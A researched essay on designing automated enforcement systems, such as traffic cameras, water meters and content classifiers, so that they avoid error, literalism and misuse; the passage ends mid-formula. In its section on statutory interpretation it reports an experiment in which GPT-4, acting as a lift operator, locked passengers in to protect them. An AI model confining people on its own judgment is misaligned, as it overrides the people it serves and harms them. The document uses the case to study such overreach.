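# Designing AI systems that enforce rules on the public without overreach

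## What automated enforcement is and what it changes

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect apparent breaches of a rule by members of the public and to decide, with little or no human judgment, what penalty follows, if any. A system that does this is an automated enforcer. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are the familiar examples. Bus-lane cameras, household water meters, quarantine apps and the classifiers that take down social media posts (programs that sort material into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed") can work the same way.

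In 2021 Dave and Paula Knight received a penalty notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath, an English city 120 miles away. Their car was not in the photograph. According to TransportXtra's *Bus lane camera’s sweater PCN was not a stitch-up* (2021), a camera had read the word "knitter" on a pedestrian's sweater as their number plate, KN19 TER. The charge had already risen from £60 to £90 because the Knights had not paid within 30 days. LADbible reported that when they phoned, the call handler burst out laughing and the council agreed to cancel the charge. Paula Knight thought it was obvious that nobody had looked at the picture. But according to Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Bus Lane Enforcement Policy* (2016), trained staff review the footage from each camera daily and issue the notices. Either a member of staff approved a picture of a pedestrian, or nobody checked it.

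### The steps of enforcement

A fine like this one passes through six steps. Someone or something observes an event, identifies the person responsible, decides whether that person broke the rule, chooses the consequence, notifies the person, and hears an appeal if one comes. In Bath the identification failed and nothing downstream caught it. The correction came only after the notice had gone out, and only because the Knights did the work. (The formal route is not onerous: Bath & North East Somerset Council takes challenges online or by post, and asks for the notice number, the registration and a code printed on the notice.)

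Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, divide enforcement more coarsely into surveillance, analysis and action, and use a red-light camera to show that a machine can do all three. A sensor detects a car entering the junction on red, though many systems allow a grace period of a tenth or fifth of a second. A computer looks up the plate and finds the registered owner. A printer produces the ticket and the post delivers it. The owner may not have been driving, but Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, point out that the owner in such cases counts as guilty until he or she names the driver.

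The Netherlands switched from people to machines unusually abruptly in 1990, when it moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a computer system to process them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a speeding case before and after the switch.

| Step | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | A police patrol notices a fast car | A roadside camera photographs it |
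| Identify | The officer stops the car and talks to the driver | The photograph gives a number plate |
| Decide | The officer judges; a prosecutor and a court may judge again | The recorded speed settles it |
| Choose the consequence | A warning, a ticket, a lower amount, or no prosecution | A fixed fine, whatever the circumstances |
| Notify | At the roadside | By letter from a collection agency, at first with no telephone number on it |
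| Hear an appeal | A driver who refuses to pay reaches the prosecutor, then a judge | The prosecutor, if the driver asks; the first official to consider the case |

Before the reform, a driver who could show that a traffic sign was missing might get the fine reduced. Bovens and Zouridis write that after the reform, the law no longer allowed this and the agency had no way to do it.

### Rules, standards and discretion

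Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance the facts that trigger it, such as driving faster than 50 km/h on a particular road. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, names an aim or a quality and leaves someone to judge each case against it. Bovens and Zouridis observe that law with an if/then structure translates easily into algorithms, while law that lists interests for an official to weigh does not. Automation has gone furthest in areas where the law already had an if/then structure.

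Even a precise rule leaves the person enforcing it some discretion. Interpretive discretion is the freedom to judge whether a rule applies to a case. An officer uses it to decide whether a driver who taps a phone in a dashboard cradle is "using" a phone. Selective discretion is the freedom not to enforce a rule that applies, as when an officer gives only a warning to a driver doing 53 in a 50 zone. A machine that compares a reading with a limit has neither kind of discretion unless someone builds in a substitute.

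The need for a substitute comes from specification gaps, which are differences between the machine-readable rule as written and what the rule was meant to require. For example, a city that wants to keep its buses moving may set a camera to flag any private car in the bus lane. The camera will then flag a driver who pulls into the lane to let an ambulance through, which the city did not want to stop. This is different from the Knights' case, a false positive in which the system penalised something that was not a breach, because this driver really was in the bus lane.

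Overreach, the broader harm, covers enforcement that punishes people the rule was not meant to punish, punishes too harshly, or serves a purpose nobody authorised. If a car breaks down in a no-stopping zone and its owner gets a new fine every ten minutes until the tow truck arrives, that is overreach even if every timestamp is correct.

### Laws that assume most breaches go unpunished

The posted limit on Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland is 55 miles per hour, but anyone who kept to it would risk being rear-ended. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, the policy analyst Peter Van Doren suggests calling strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The strict text pleases activists, while the weak enforcement, which is harder to see, spares the larger number of voters with milder views.

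A less cynical explanation is that every ticket takes up an officer's time, so a legislature can forbid a great deal and rely on the police to focus on what matters. The size of the fine will also reflect this limited enforcement. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, deterrence depends roughly on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. A $100 fine with a 0.4% chance of detection costs the offender 40 cents per breach on average. If detection becomes certain and the fine stays the same, each breach costs $100, which is 250 times as much, although nobody voted for the increase.

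Those percentages come from Fresno, California, which limits summer lawn watering to three nights a week. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) found that 68% of households broke the restrictions at least once in the summer of 2016, and that the city's five part-time inspectors sanctioned 0.4% of violations. The city already had smart meters in every single-family home. From July to September 2018, the researchers and the city randomly assigned households to either the old inspections or automatic detection by meter, with 88,904 households in the final analysis. The automated enforcement came close to perfect enforcement, in which every breach of a rule as written is detected and punished, although Fresno penalised only one violation a month and gave only a warning for the first month.

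Automatic detection raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by about 3%. Calls to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102%, and within weeks the city had to suspend sanctions for twelve days to clear the backlog. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to allow more watering hours, halve the maximum fine and forbid fines based on meter readings.

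This episode doesn't settle what the public thinks of perfect enforcement. Some callers objected to the experiment itself, which had given neighbours different thresholds by lottery, and wealthy households and heavy water users complained the most. The meters also could not tell a sprinkler from a shower, so the city treated any use above 300 gallons an hour during banned hours as outdoor watering. Still, the council's vote is hard to explain unless the old rule had been tolerable mainly because almost nobody was fined for breaking it. The council relaxed the rule and also banned meter-based fines, though it could have kept the meters and relaxed the rule until it was fit for full enforcement.

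### From the street to the software

The political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is the classic account of the people whom such systems replace. It argues that police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public also make policy, because their routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If officers ignore anyone less than five miles an hour over the speed limit, the limit in practice is five miles an hour higher than the posted one. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) also uses speeding to make this point.

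Officials can use their discretion unfairly. Those who ran Dutch student grants once gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

Software removed those officials, but Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion moved to the people who design the system. To turn a statute into decision trees, designers must choose definitions, pin down vague terms and settle which databases feed which decisions. The designers of the Dutch student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a particular way, and that interpretation applied to every student until an administrative court rejected it. A designer's odd reading of the rules affects everyone at once, rather than only the people one officer meets, and the designer may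 never learn of it. Bovens and Zouridis call an organisation built like this a system-level bureaucracy. They report that nobody explicitly debated whether the change was desirable in the cases they studied.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found the pattern well established. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The people who build the systems have become the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". Later research qualifies this account, finding that inspectors with new software protected their freedom of action. One pair of Dutch studies concluded that front-line discretion had continued out of sight. Hidden discretion is worse than open discretion or none, because nobody can hold an official to account for a choice that is not acknowledged.

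Alkhatib and Bernstein use the term "street-level algorithms" for systems that make decisions directly about people, such as content classifiers and bail recommendation tools. They argue that a human official can recognize a strange case and rethink the rule before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with great confidence, and can revise it only after somebody reports the mistake. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, Facebook amended its nudity policy, and its moderators had to work out what counted. They argued through each question as it came up, such as whether the baby had to be feeding, or whether an older child or an adult was acceptable. A nudity detector removes whatever resembles the images it was trained to remove.

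The argument fits the classifiers of 2019 better than it fits current language models, which can read a policy and reason about an unfamiliar case before they answer. It applies fully to a camera that compares a car's speed with a threshold.

### The debate over perfect enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues turn these worries into a design principle. They want designers to preserve inefficiency (the time and money each case takes) and indeterminacy (the possibility that a human being will decide otherwise), because they see both as protections. Whoever automates one stage of enforcement should keep or add a proportionate amount of both at another stage. For example, a person should interpret what sensors flag, review the decisions software makes, and hear appeals against the penalties it issues. Legal limits count as well. Police need authorisation for a wiretap, which keeps the number of wiretaps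 far below what the technology would allow. Iowa City went further than most, with an ordinance that bans automatic traffic surveillance unless an officer is present, witnesses the event and issues the ticket on the spot.

The article gives several reasons, some stronger than others. One is that criminal law often excuses a person who broke a rule to prevent something worse, such as a driver speeding to a hospital, and a designer has to foresee every such excuse before the system goes live. Another is the number of penalties such a system can issue. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that a system using a continuous stream of speed readings could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip on a commuting route that never had more than two police cars. The most ambitious reason is that a state able to punish every breach immediately might have stopped Martin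 Luther King and Gandhi, who broke laws in order to change them.

Penney and Schneier extend that last worry to a hypothetical government that sends each person individual legal instructions in real time and records every failure to comply. They argue that such orders would make people afraid to speak or act freely, and they would confine automated enforcement to areas where that effect is less likely. This seems the right way to limit the political argument, which applies strongly to laws on speech and protest but very little to a speed limit outside a school.

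"Inefficiency" is a troublesome principle because it covers both a low chance of getting caught and the use of judgment, which have different effects. A low chance of getting caught helps a driver rushing to hospital as much as one showing off to friends, and only judgment can tell them apart. Where officers decide whom to stop, the chance of getting caught is also unequal, because police leniency has its own biases. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh's argument that widespread automated enforcement would eliminate traffic stops that officers make as a pretext to look for other crimes.

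A large part of the case for cameras is that they avoid traffic stops, which are the most common contact between American police and the public. Some stops turn fatal. A camera does not search the car, and it charges the same fine to everyone it records at the same speed. The old Dutch grants office's decisions were not that consistent. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies showing that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them.

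*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) examines the effect on crashes in New York City, which switched on about 2,000 speed cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in collisions where a camera has just started work with the change over the same period where none has, so that citywide trends cancel out. Injuries fell by an average of 2.5% a month and collisions by 5%. Over the first seven months, these falls compounded to 16% for injuries and 30% for collisions.

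Rutgers University's *STUDY: Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) lists the research's main limits: it covers one city, counts only crashes reported to the police, and concerns cameras in school zones, which may not work the same way elsewhere. The injury figure is close to the results of other studies, though. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, estimated 15% fewer collisions at camera sites in England. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a 14% fall in crashes in New York between 2019 and 2021. The US Department of Transportation's *Before-After Study Using Chicago Crash Data Estimated 12 Percent Reduction* (2024) describes an evaluation that found 12% fewer injury crashes in Chicago. The 30% fall in collisions is about twice what the other studies found and deserves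 more caution.

Drivers also change their habits, which makes an endless stream of tickets less likely. In San Francisco, after a year of cameras at 33 locations, the share of vehicles going 10 mph or more over the limit had dropped by 79% on average, according to the US Department of Transportation (2026). Automated enforcement changed sprinkler use in Fresno far less.

This evidence supports Hartzog and colleagues' proposal to keep human judgment at the points of decision and appeal, but not their proposal to discard tickets at random. Throwing tickets away would probably lose some of the safety benefit, since the New York effects were largest where camera enforcement was most intense, and it would not specifically help drivers with a good excuse. Human judgment takes staff time but leaves the cameras in place. New York also limits enforcement without randomness, by confining its speed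 cameras to school zones, where the case for the rule is strongest, and leaving other streets to older methods.

### Three routes to overreach

Automated enforcement goes wrong by error, by literalism and by misuse.

Error means that the system gets the facts wrong. The Knights' fine is a small example. In a larger one, New York's bus-mounted cameras wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes for blocking bus lanes, including more than 870 in legal parking spots, according to Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*. The transit authority blamed programming and mapping problems, cancelled the violations and promised refunds. Unlike a careless officer's scattered mistakes, a mapping error recurs at the same kerb every day until somebody notices.

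Literalism means that the system gets the facts right but applies the words of the rule against their purpose. It affected the ambulance driver in the bus lane and the patients whom Moscow's quarantine app fined for missing a selfie request. Bovens and Zouridis see this as a new form of arbitrariness, caused by "excessive rigidity" rather than by biased officials. Better sensors don't fix it, because a more accurate camera catches more drivers who made way for ambulances. Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rule when its result is plainly unjust, and channels through which people can report circumstances that the software has no field for.

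Misuse means that those in charge use the system for purposes other than the one it was set up for, or tune it to serve themselves. Revenue is a common motive. Hartzog and colleagues cite an article by Christopher Walker that accuses American states of manipulating the length of yellow lights to make money from red-light cameras. A driver caught this way did run a red light, so the ticket is correct under the rule as written. Neither an accuracy check nor a hardship clause would expose the problem, because the system is doing what its owners want. Only limits on the owners, enforced by someone else, can help.

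## Writing the rule so that a machine can apply it

Even a speed limit can produce very different results depending on how it is programmed, although applying it only means comparing two numbers and the driver's intentions don't matter. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) describes an experiment in which some programs gave a driver no tickets for a one-hour commute, while another gave the same driver more than 500.

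### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The researchers took speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute. They also built a second dataset by hand, with realistic speed limits for the route. They gave both datasets to 52 programmers, each of whom independently wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets.

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second had to follow the law's intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. A third had a spoken briefing and worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

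Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that 52 students had the same data, but the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students in the letter-of-the-law group in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The students differed over questions that had never needed a legal answer, such as whether a run of readings above the limit is one offence or many, and whether a longer run is a worse offence.

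That range pools all three groups, so some of the spread comes from the researchers' instructions and not from the programmers. But a real statute contains no instruction to follow its letter or its intent, so the programmer has to make that choice too.

The researchers therefore warned against handing the coding to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision from somebody with the authority to make rules. They also wanted a body to set standards for such systems, and they wanted the public to be able to examine the code. Harry Surden, who chaired the session where they presented the paper, pointed out that TurboTax, a program for filling in American tax returns, already contains many legal judgments that the tax authority accepts more or less without question.

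After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes provided she could build in a backdoor for herself.

### Counting the offences in one drive

An invented drive shows where such differences come from. The limit is 50 km/h, and a sensor in the car records the speed every ten seconds:

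48, 52, 57, 58, 54, 56, 59, 53, 57, 52, 49, 47, 51, 52, 49, 46

A strict program counts any speed above 50 km/h, while a tolerant one counts only speeds above 55. The number of offences also depends on how a single offence is defined.

| One offence is | No tolerance (above 50) | 5 km/h tolerance (above 55) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each sample | 11 | 5 |
| Each continuous stretch | 2 | 3 |
| Each trip | 1 | 1 |

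At $100 an offence, the fines for the drive range from $100 to $1,100. If the sensor took a reading every second, the strict program that counts samples would find about 110 offences and charge about $11,000 for the same driving. Counting samples makes the fine depend on the quality of the sensor.

In the middle row, the tolerance raises the driver's count from two offences to three. The car goes above 50 at the second reading and stays there until the tenth, which the strict program counts as one offence. The tolerant program counts three, because the speed dips below the tolerance line twice, to 54 and then to 53. It ignores the strict program's second offence, at 51 and 52, because those speeds are within the tolerance. If the rule instead says that an offence begins above 55 and ends only when the speed is back at 50 or less, the drive contains one offence. A drafter who writes only "allow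 a tolerance of 5 km/h" has not specified when an offence ends.

Counting by trip is simple, but it treats ten seconds of speeding the same as an hour of it, and someone must decide whether stopping for petrol starts a new trip. Lost readings can also change the count. If the sensor fails to record the sixth reading, a strict program that treats the gap as lawful driving now counts three stretches of speeding, while one that carries the previous reading forward still counts two.

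### The gaps a drafter has to close

Most of these choices recur in any rule that a machine enforces.

| Gap | What the drafter has to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Unit of offence | Whether a reading, a stretch, a trip or a day makes one breach |
| Tolerance | How far past the limit enforcement begins, and whether the boundary figure itself counts |
| Timing | When the rule applies, and over what period repeat breaches add up |
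| Missing data | What the system does when a reading is absent or implausible |
| Exceptions | Which excuses the system can recognise, and who considers the others |
| Conflicting rules | Which instruction prevails when two apply |
| Legal validity | Who confirms that the rule is in force at this place on this date |

Some tolerance is hard to avoid. In the West Point experiment, the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a strict program would have fined a driver who was doing everything possible to comply. But the tolerance must be as precise as the limit. Techdirt's *Ohio Town Refunds 980 Speed Camera Tickets* (2010) describes a town that told drivers it would ticket them at 11 mph over the limit and then ticketed some at 10 mph over. The town refunded almost $100,000. Techdirt's own short account gives the policy both as 11 mph over and as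 "more than 11", a difference that a person might not notice but that a programmer would have to resolve.

In Queensland the fault was in the rule for repeat offences. Drivers caught twice within a year using a phone or driving without a seatbelt receive double demerit points, which count towards losing a licence. Information Age reports that between November 2021 and August 2023 the state wrongly doubled the points of 1,842 drivers after its cameras detected passengers without seatbelts. The state suspended 121 of these drivers and put 632 on good behaviour bonds. The minister responsible, Mark Bailey, apologised and promised to reverse the extra points. He said the offences and fines were all correct, and that the fault lay "solely in the application of double demerit points in specific circumstances".

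Staff had reviewed the images before any penalty went out. But a photograph can show only that a passenger wore no seatbelt. Whether that makes the driver a repeat offender depends on definitions elsewhere in the system: which offences count as the same kind, whether a passenger's offence counts towards the driver's total, and when the year starts. Image review can miss an error in one of these definitions for 22 months because the images themselves are correct.

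Data can also be misleading. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a proper stop because its wheels had stopped turning. They also imagine one that drives at 15 mph on a freeway because a repair crew left an electronic construction-zone sign behind. Potholes, fallen trees and ice can also give drivers good reasons to break a rule, so the drafter has to decide which exceptions to code and which to leave to a person.

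*Tribunal cancels £160 Putney Embankment fine over contradictory signs* (Putney.news, 2026) reports that a London tribunal cancelled a fine for a turn because Wandsworth council's two signs there contradicted each other. The council was adding cameras at the same spot. Someone has to resolve conflicts like this and decide whether the turn is forbidden before a camera can enforce the rule.

The last gap is the easiest to forget because engineers naturally take the rule itself as given. From October 2023 to October 2024, a temporary 40 mph limit applied to part of the A20, a main road out of south-east London. BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt* reported on 2 November 2026 that drivers were each fined £100 and given three penalty points, and that some had faced losing their licences or jobs. Weston (2026), in *'This could not be simpler'*, put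 the sum at stake at £6 million and reported demands that the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, prove the fines lawful. The London Assembly, the city's elected assembly, repeated its call for an independent investigation in *A20 temporary speed limits need investigating*.

More accurate speed measurements would not have helped anyone on the A20. The measuring device needs legal standing too. *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that England lost 154 variable speed cameras in November 2026 when the Home Office revoked their approval. A simple precaution would be to store every limit with the legal order behind it and that order's start and end dates, and to block penalties when the order or its dates are missing. This would catch an expired or absent order, but a lawyer would still need to spot one that was drawn up wrongly, preferably before any fines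 are issued.

### A clear rule that baseball decided not to enforce

Even if a written rule has no gaps, people may not want it enforced. Major League Baseball spent seven years on this problem. A pitch the batter lets go by is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a ball if it misses. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies how the league automated these calls. It draws on interviews with seven league executives and eleven fans, visits to games and umpire training camps, and league documents.

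Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as running from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured in his batting stance. The zone is as deep as the plate, and a ball that clips any part of it is a strike. The Automated Ball-Strike System, which now tracks pitches with twelve high-speed cameras, instead uses a flat, upright rectangle at the midpoint of the plate, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's standing height and its bottom at 27%.

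The league reached those figures through trials, mostly in lower leagues.

| From | What the league tried |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | A zone with depth, 17 inches wide, scaled to the batter's height; the machine calls every pitch |
| 2020 | A width of 19 inches |
| 2021 | A flat zone, at the front of the plate and then further back; top at 56% of height, bottom at 28% |
| 2022 | Top at 51%, bottom at 27%; some games let teams challenge the umpire's calls instead |
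| 2023 | Top and bottom set by stance; width back to 17 inches; flat zone at the midpoint |
| 2024 | Top at 53.5% of height, bottom at 27%; challenges only |

The league dropped the zone's depth because of curveballs. A curveball can fall so steeply that it clips the box while looking unhittable. Under the rulebook that is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, and players complained when the machine followed the rulebook. The league asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, then moved the flat zone back from the front of the plate until it missed most of them. It also gave up measuring the batter's stance because the tracking was unreliable and had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder.

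The league set the percentages with a commercial purpose. Fans like action, so it wanted more balls in play and hoped that a smaller zone would reduce strikeouts. Strikeouts fell, but walks rose to match. The final zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling, and in testing it reduced strikeouts slightly.

The league also had to decide how much to leave to the machine. In the challenge format it adopted for the 2026 season, umpires call every pitch and a team can appeal to the machine until it has lost two appeals. In the league's own 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this format, 38% preferred umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to call everything. Among fans, 47% preferred the challenge format, 30% umpires alone, and 23% the machine. Games in the highest minor league that year averaged about four challenges, on roughly 1% of pitches.

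Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology becomes the rule, and that designers should ask how people experience it as well as how closely it matches the written rule. They apply this to speed cameras, many of which fine drivers only when they exceed the posted limit by several miles an hour. One fan they interviewed called the baseball system "99% accurate", although it enforces a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook.

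The technology that enforces a rule does become the rule, but public acceptance is a weaker test for a public authority than for a sports league. A baseball league can change its own rules, and a bad call affects one pitch. An automated traffic enforcement system can satisfy most drivers while treating a few very badly, and the agency that runs it usually has no authority to change the law. Like the league, the agency could still try out several versions of the rule with the people affected, have a reason for each change, and publish the version it enforces.

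### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

Rules in ordinary language raise a form of the same problem, because a language model that enforces a content policy has to interpret it for each post, and two models may interpret it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating such rules the way legal systems treat vague statutes. The paper is about the principles that developers use to shape an AI model's own behaviour, but its method needs only a rule, some cases and several readers, so it could equally apply to rules for the public.

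One of their examples is a small case of overreach. They asked GPT-4 to act as a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentioned that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then got in and asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. Asimov's text can support either locking them in or letting them out.

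Legal systems limit this kind of freedom mainly through legislatures and agencies, which rewrite unclear rules, and through judges, who follow canons of interpretation, or shared conventions for reading a text. Under one canon, if two provisions adopted together truly contradict each other, neither has effect. The Putney tribunal treated its two signs similarly.

To measure inconsistency, He and colleagues give the same rule and the same case to a panel of readers, each of whom decides whether the case complies. If *p* is the share who say yes, the disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

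D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. One dissenter on a panel of five gives 0.72, and one on a panel of twelve gives 0.41.

In the first test, the panel of five open-weight language models applied 56 rules, adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models, to 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%.

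He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to follow the same interpretive strategy. The twelve strategies tested were a narrow reading of the text, a broad reading by purpose, and ten based on more specific canons. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule, and for some rules only a few of the twelve made a difference.

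The second test changed the rules instead. One model played all twelve readers, using a different strategy for each. A smaller model proposed rewordings, and the program kept whichever wording caused the least disagreement on a set of difficult conversations. It repeated this until the gains became small. In a variant, the researchers trained the rewriting model by trial and error, with a penalty for straying too far from the original text. They chose five rules with high disagreement and measured the results on 5,000 new conversations.

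| Original duty | Revised duty | Disagreement before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
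| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce such risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Changing a few words reduced disagreement by between 72% and 95%. The top row suggests why. A chatbot's recipe for soup does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original rule and a relaxed reader could say that it doesn't. Under the revised rule, everyone can agree that the recipe is fine. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet this rule has gone from a duty to act to a duty to refrain. In a real statute that would be a serious political choice, but here a program made it to increase agreement.

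He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. A speed camera that issued a ticket for every reading would be perfectly consistent, but it would ticket drivers who weren't speeding. The improvement may also be smaller outside the experiments, since one model playing twelve readers may produce more agreement than twelve people would. In theory, He and colleagues aim to minimise disagreement in the worst case, but in the experiments they minimised the average, which can be low even when the panel splits evenly on a few cases. An automated enforcer could wrongly punish the people in those cases.

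The method is therefore safer for finding gaps in a rule than for filling them. When a case splits the panel, whoever has the authority to make the rule should decide it. The same applies when independent programs implementing one law produce different tickets for the same drive.

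## Setting the threshold for unclear cases

Even a well-written rule leaves cases where it is unclear whether anyone broke it. Suppose a roadside camera photographs a driver holding a dark rectangle that is probably a phone but could be a wallet. An automated enforcer represents this doubt as the probability of a breach, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach to moderating social media posts. A model reads a policy and a post, estimates the probability that the post violates the policy, and compares that probability with a threshold.

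### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Let p be the probability that the driver broke the rule. If the system fines the driver, there is a probability of 1 − p that the fine is wrong, and a wrongful fine has a cost, C_fp (short for "false positive"). If the system lets the driver go, there is a probability of p that it has missed a breach, at a cost of C_fn ("false negative"). On average, fining costs (1 − p) × C_fp and letting the driver go costs p × C_fn. Fining is the cheaper choice when

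(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Only the ratio between the two costs matters.

| A wrongful penalty is as bad as | Penalise only above |
| --- | --- |
| 1 missed breach | 50% |
| 10 missed breaches | 90.9% |
| 100 missed breaches | 99.0% |

The middle row is close to the view of the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

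The formula also works backwards. Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful penalty is compared with a missed violation, even if nobody discussed it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of content moderation models, Chance and Chang (2026) describe Google's ShieldGemma, which treats a post as a violation when the probability passes 0.5. That threshold is right only if removing a harmless post is exactly as bad as leaving up a hateful one. For Perspective, an older tool that scores posts for toxicity, they used a threshold of 0.7, which would make a wrongful removal a little over twice as bad as a miss.

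The agency that chooses the threshold doesn't bear most of the consequences of its mistakes. A wrongly fined driver loses the money, the time spent disputing the fine and perhaps a licence, while the agency collects the fine. An agency that counted only its own budget would set C_fp near zero and issue fines on very weak evidence. The costs should therefore include harm to the public, and if an agency publishes its ratio, people can dispute a specific number.

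The harm done by a missed violation or a wrongful penalty varies with the rule and the penalty. Missing an image of child abuse is far worse than missing an insult, and wrongly suspending a licence is far worse than wrongly sending a warning letter. One system may need several thresholds, with a low one for a warning and a much higher one for a suspension.

All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. About 90% of the photographs that score 0.9 should show a real breach. A model with this property is called calibrated. A classifier's raw scores often aren't calibrated, so the designer has to check them against cases that people have already decided.

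### Passing the case to a person

With only two choices and a threshold of 90.9%, a driver at 91% gets a fine and a driver at 90% gets nothing. Abstention adds a third choice, in which the system declines to decide and passes the case to a person. Call its cost C_a. It covers the reviewer's wages, the delay, and the harm from any mistakes the reviewer makes. Abstaining is cheaper than letting the driver go when C_a is less than p × C_fn, and cheaper than fining when C_a is less than (1 − p) × C_fp. So the system should

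- let the driver go if p < C_a / C_fn
- fine the driver if p > 1 − C_a / C_fp
- pass the case to a person if p is in between.

Suppose a missed breach costs society $100 and a wrongful fine costs $1,000.

| Cost of one review | Let go below | Fine without review above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 5% | 99.5% |
| $50 | 50% | 95% |
| $91 or more | 90.9% | 90.9% |

In the last row the two limits have met, so no case is worth reviewing and the original threshold returns. When review is cheap, a fine without any human involvement is almost never the best choice. (Abstention can also mean dropping the case. That costs the same as letting the driver go, so the formula already covers it.)

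The calculation assumes that the cost per review stays the same however many there are. This assumption fails when cases arrive faster than people can read them. The calculation also depends on whether reviewers catch errors. If they approve nearly everything, C_a for an innocent driver is the reviewer's wages plus most of the cost of a wrongful fine.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

A threshold that looks strict can still produce mostly wrongful penalties if few people break the rule. In Queensland, software assesses each photograph from the state's phone and seatbelt cameras, staff at the camera supplier review the photographs it flags, and staff at the state's revenue office decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives unusually complete figures for this process, with the number of cases at each stage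 in 2024.

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage | Share of all assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software assesses | 208.4 million | | 100% |
| Supplier's staff review | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| State's staff review | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| State issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

Only about one in 24 cases that the software flagged ended in a fine, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real breaches) was about 4%. That would have been disastrous if the software had issued fines by itself, but it is defensible when the software only filters cases for human reviewers. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

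Suppose a supplier now offers software that catches every breach and wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful cases, and the state lets it issue fines without review. Precision depends on the base rate b (the share of all cases that are breaches), the share s of breaches that the software catches, and the false positive rate f:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

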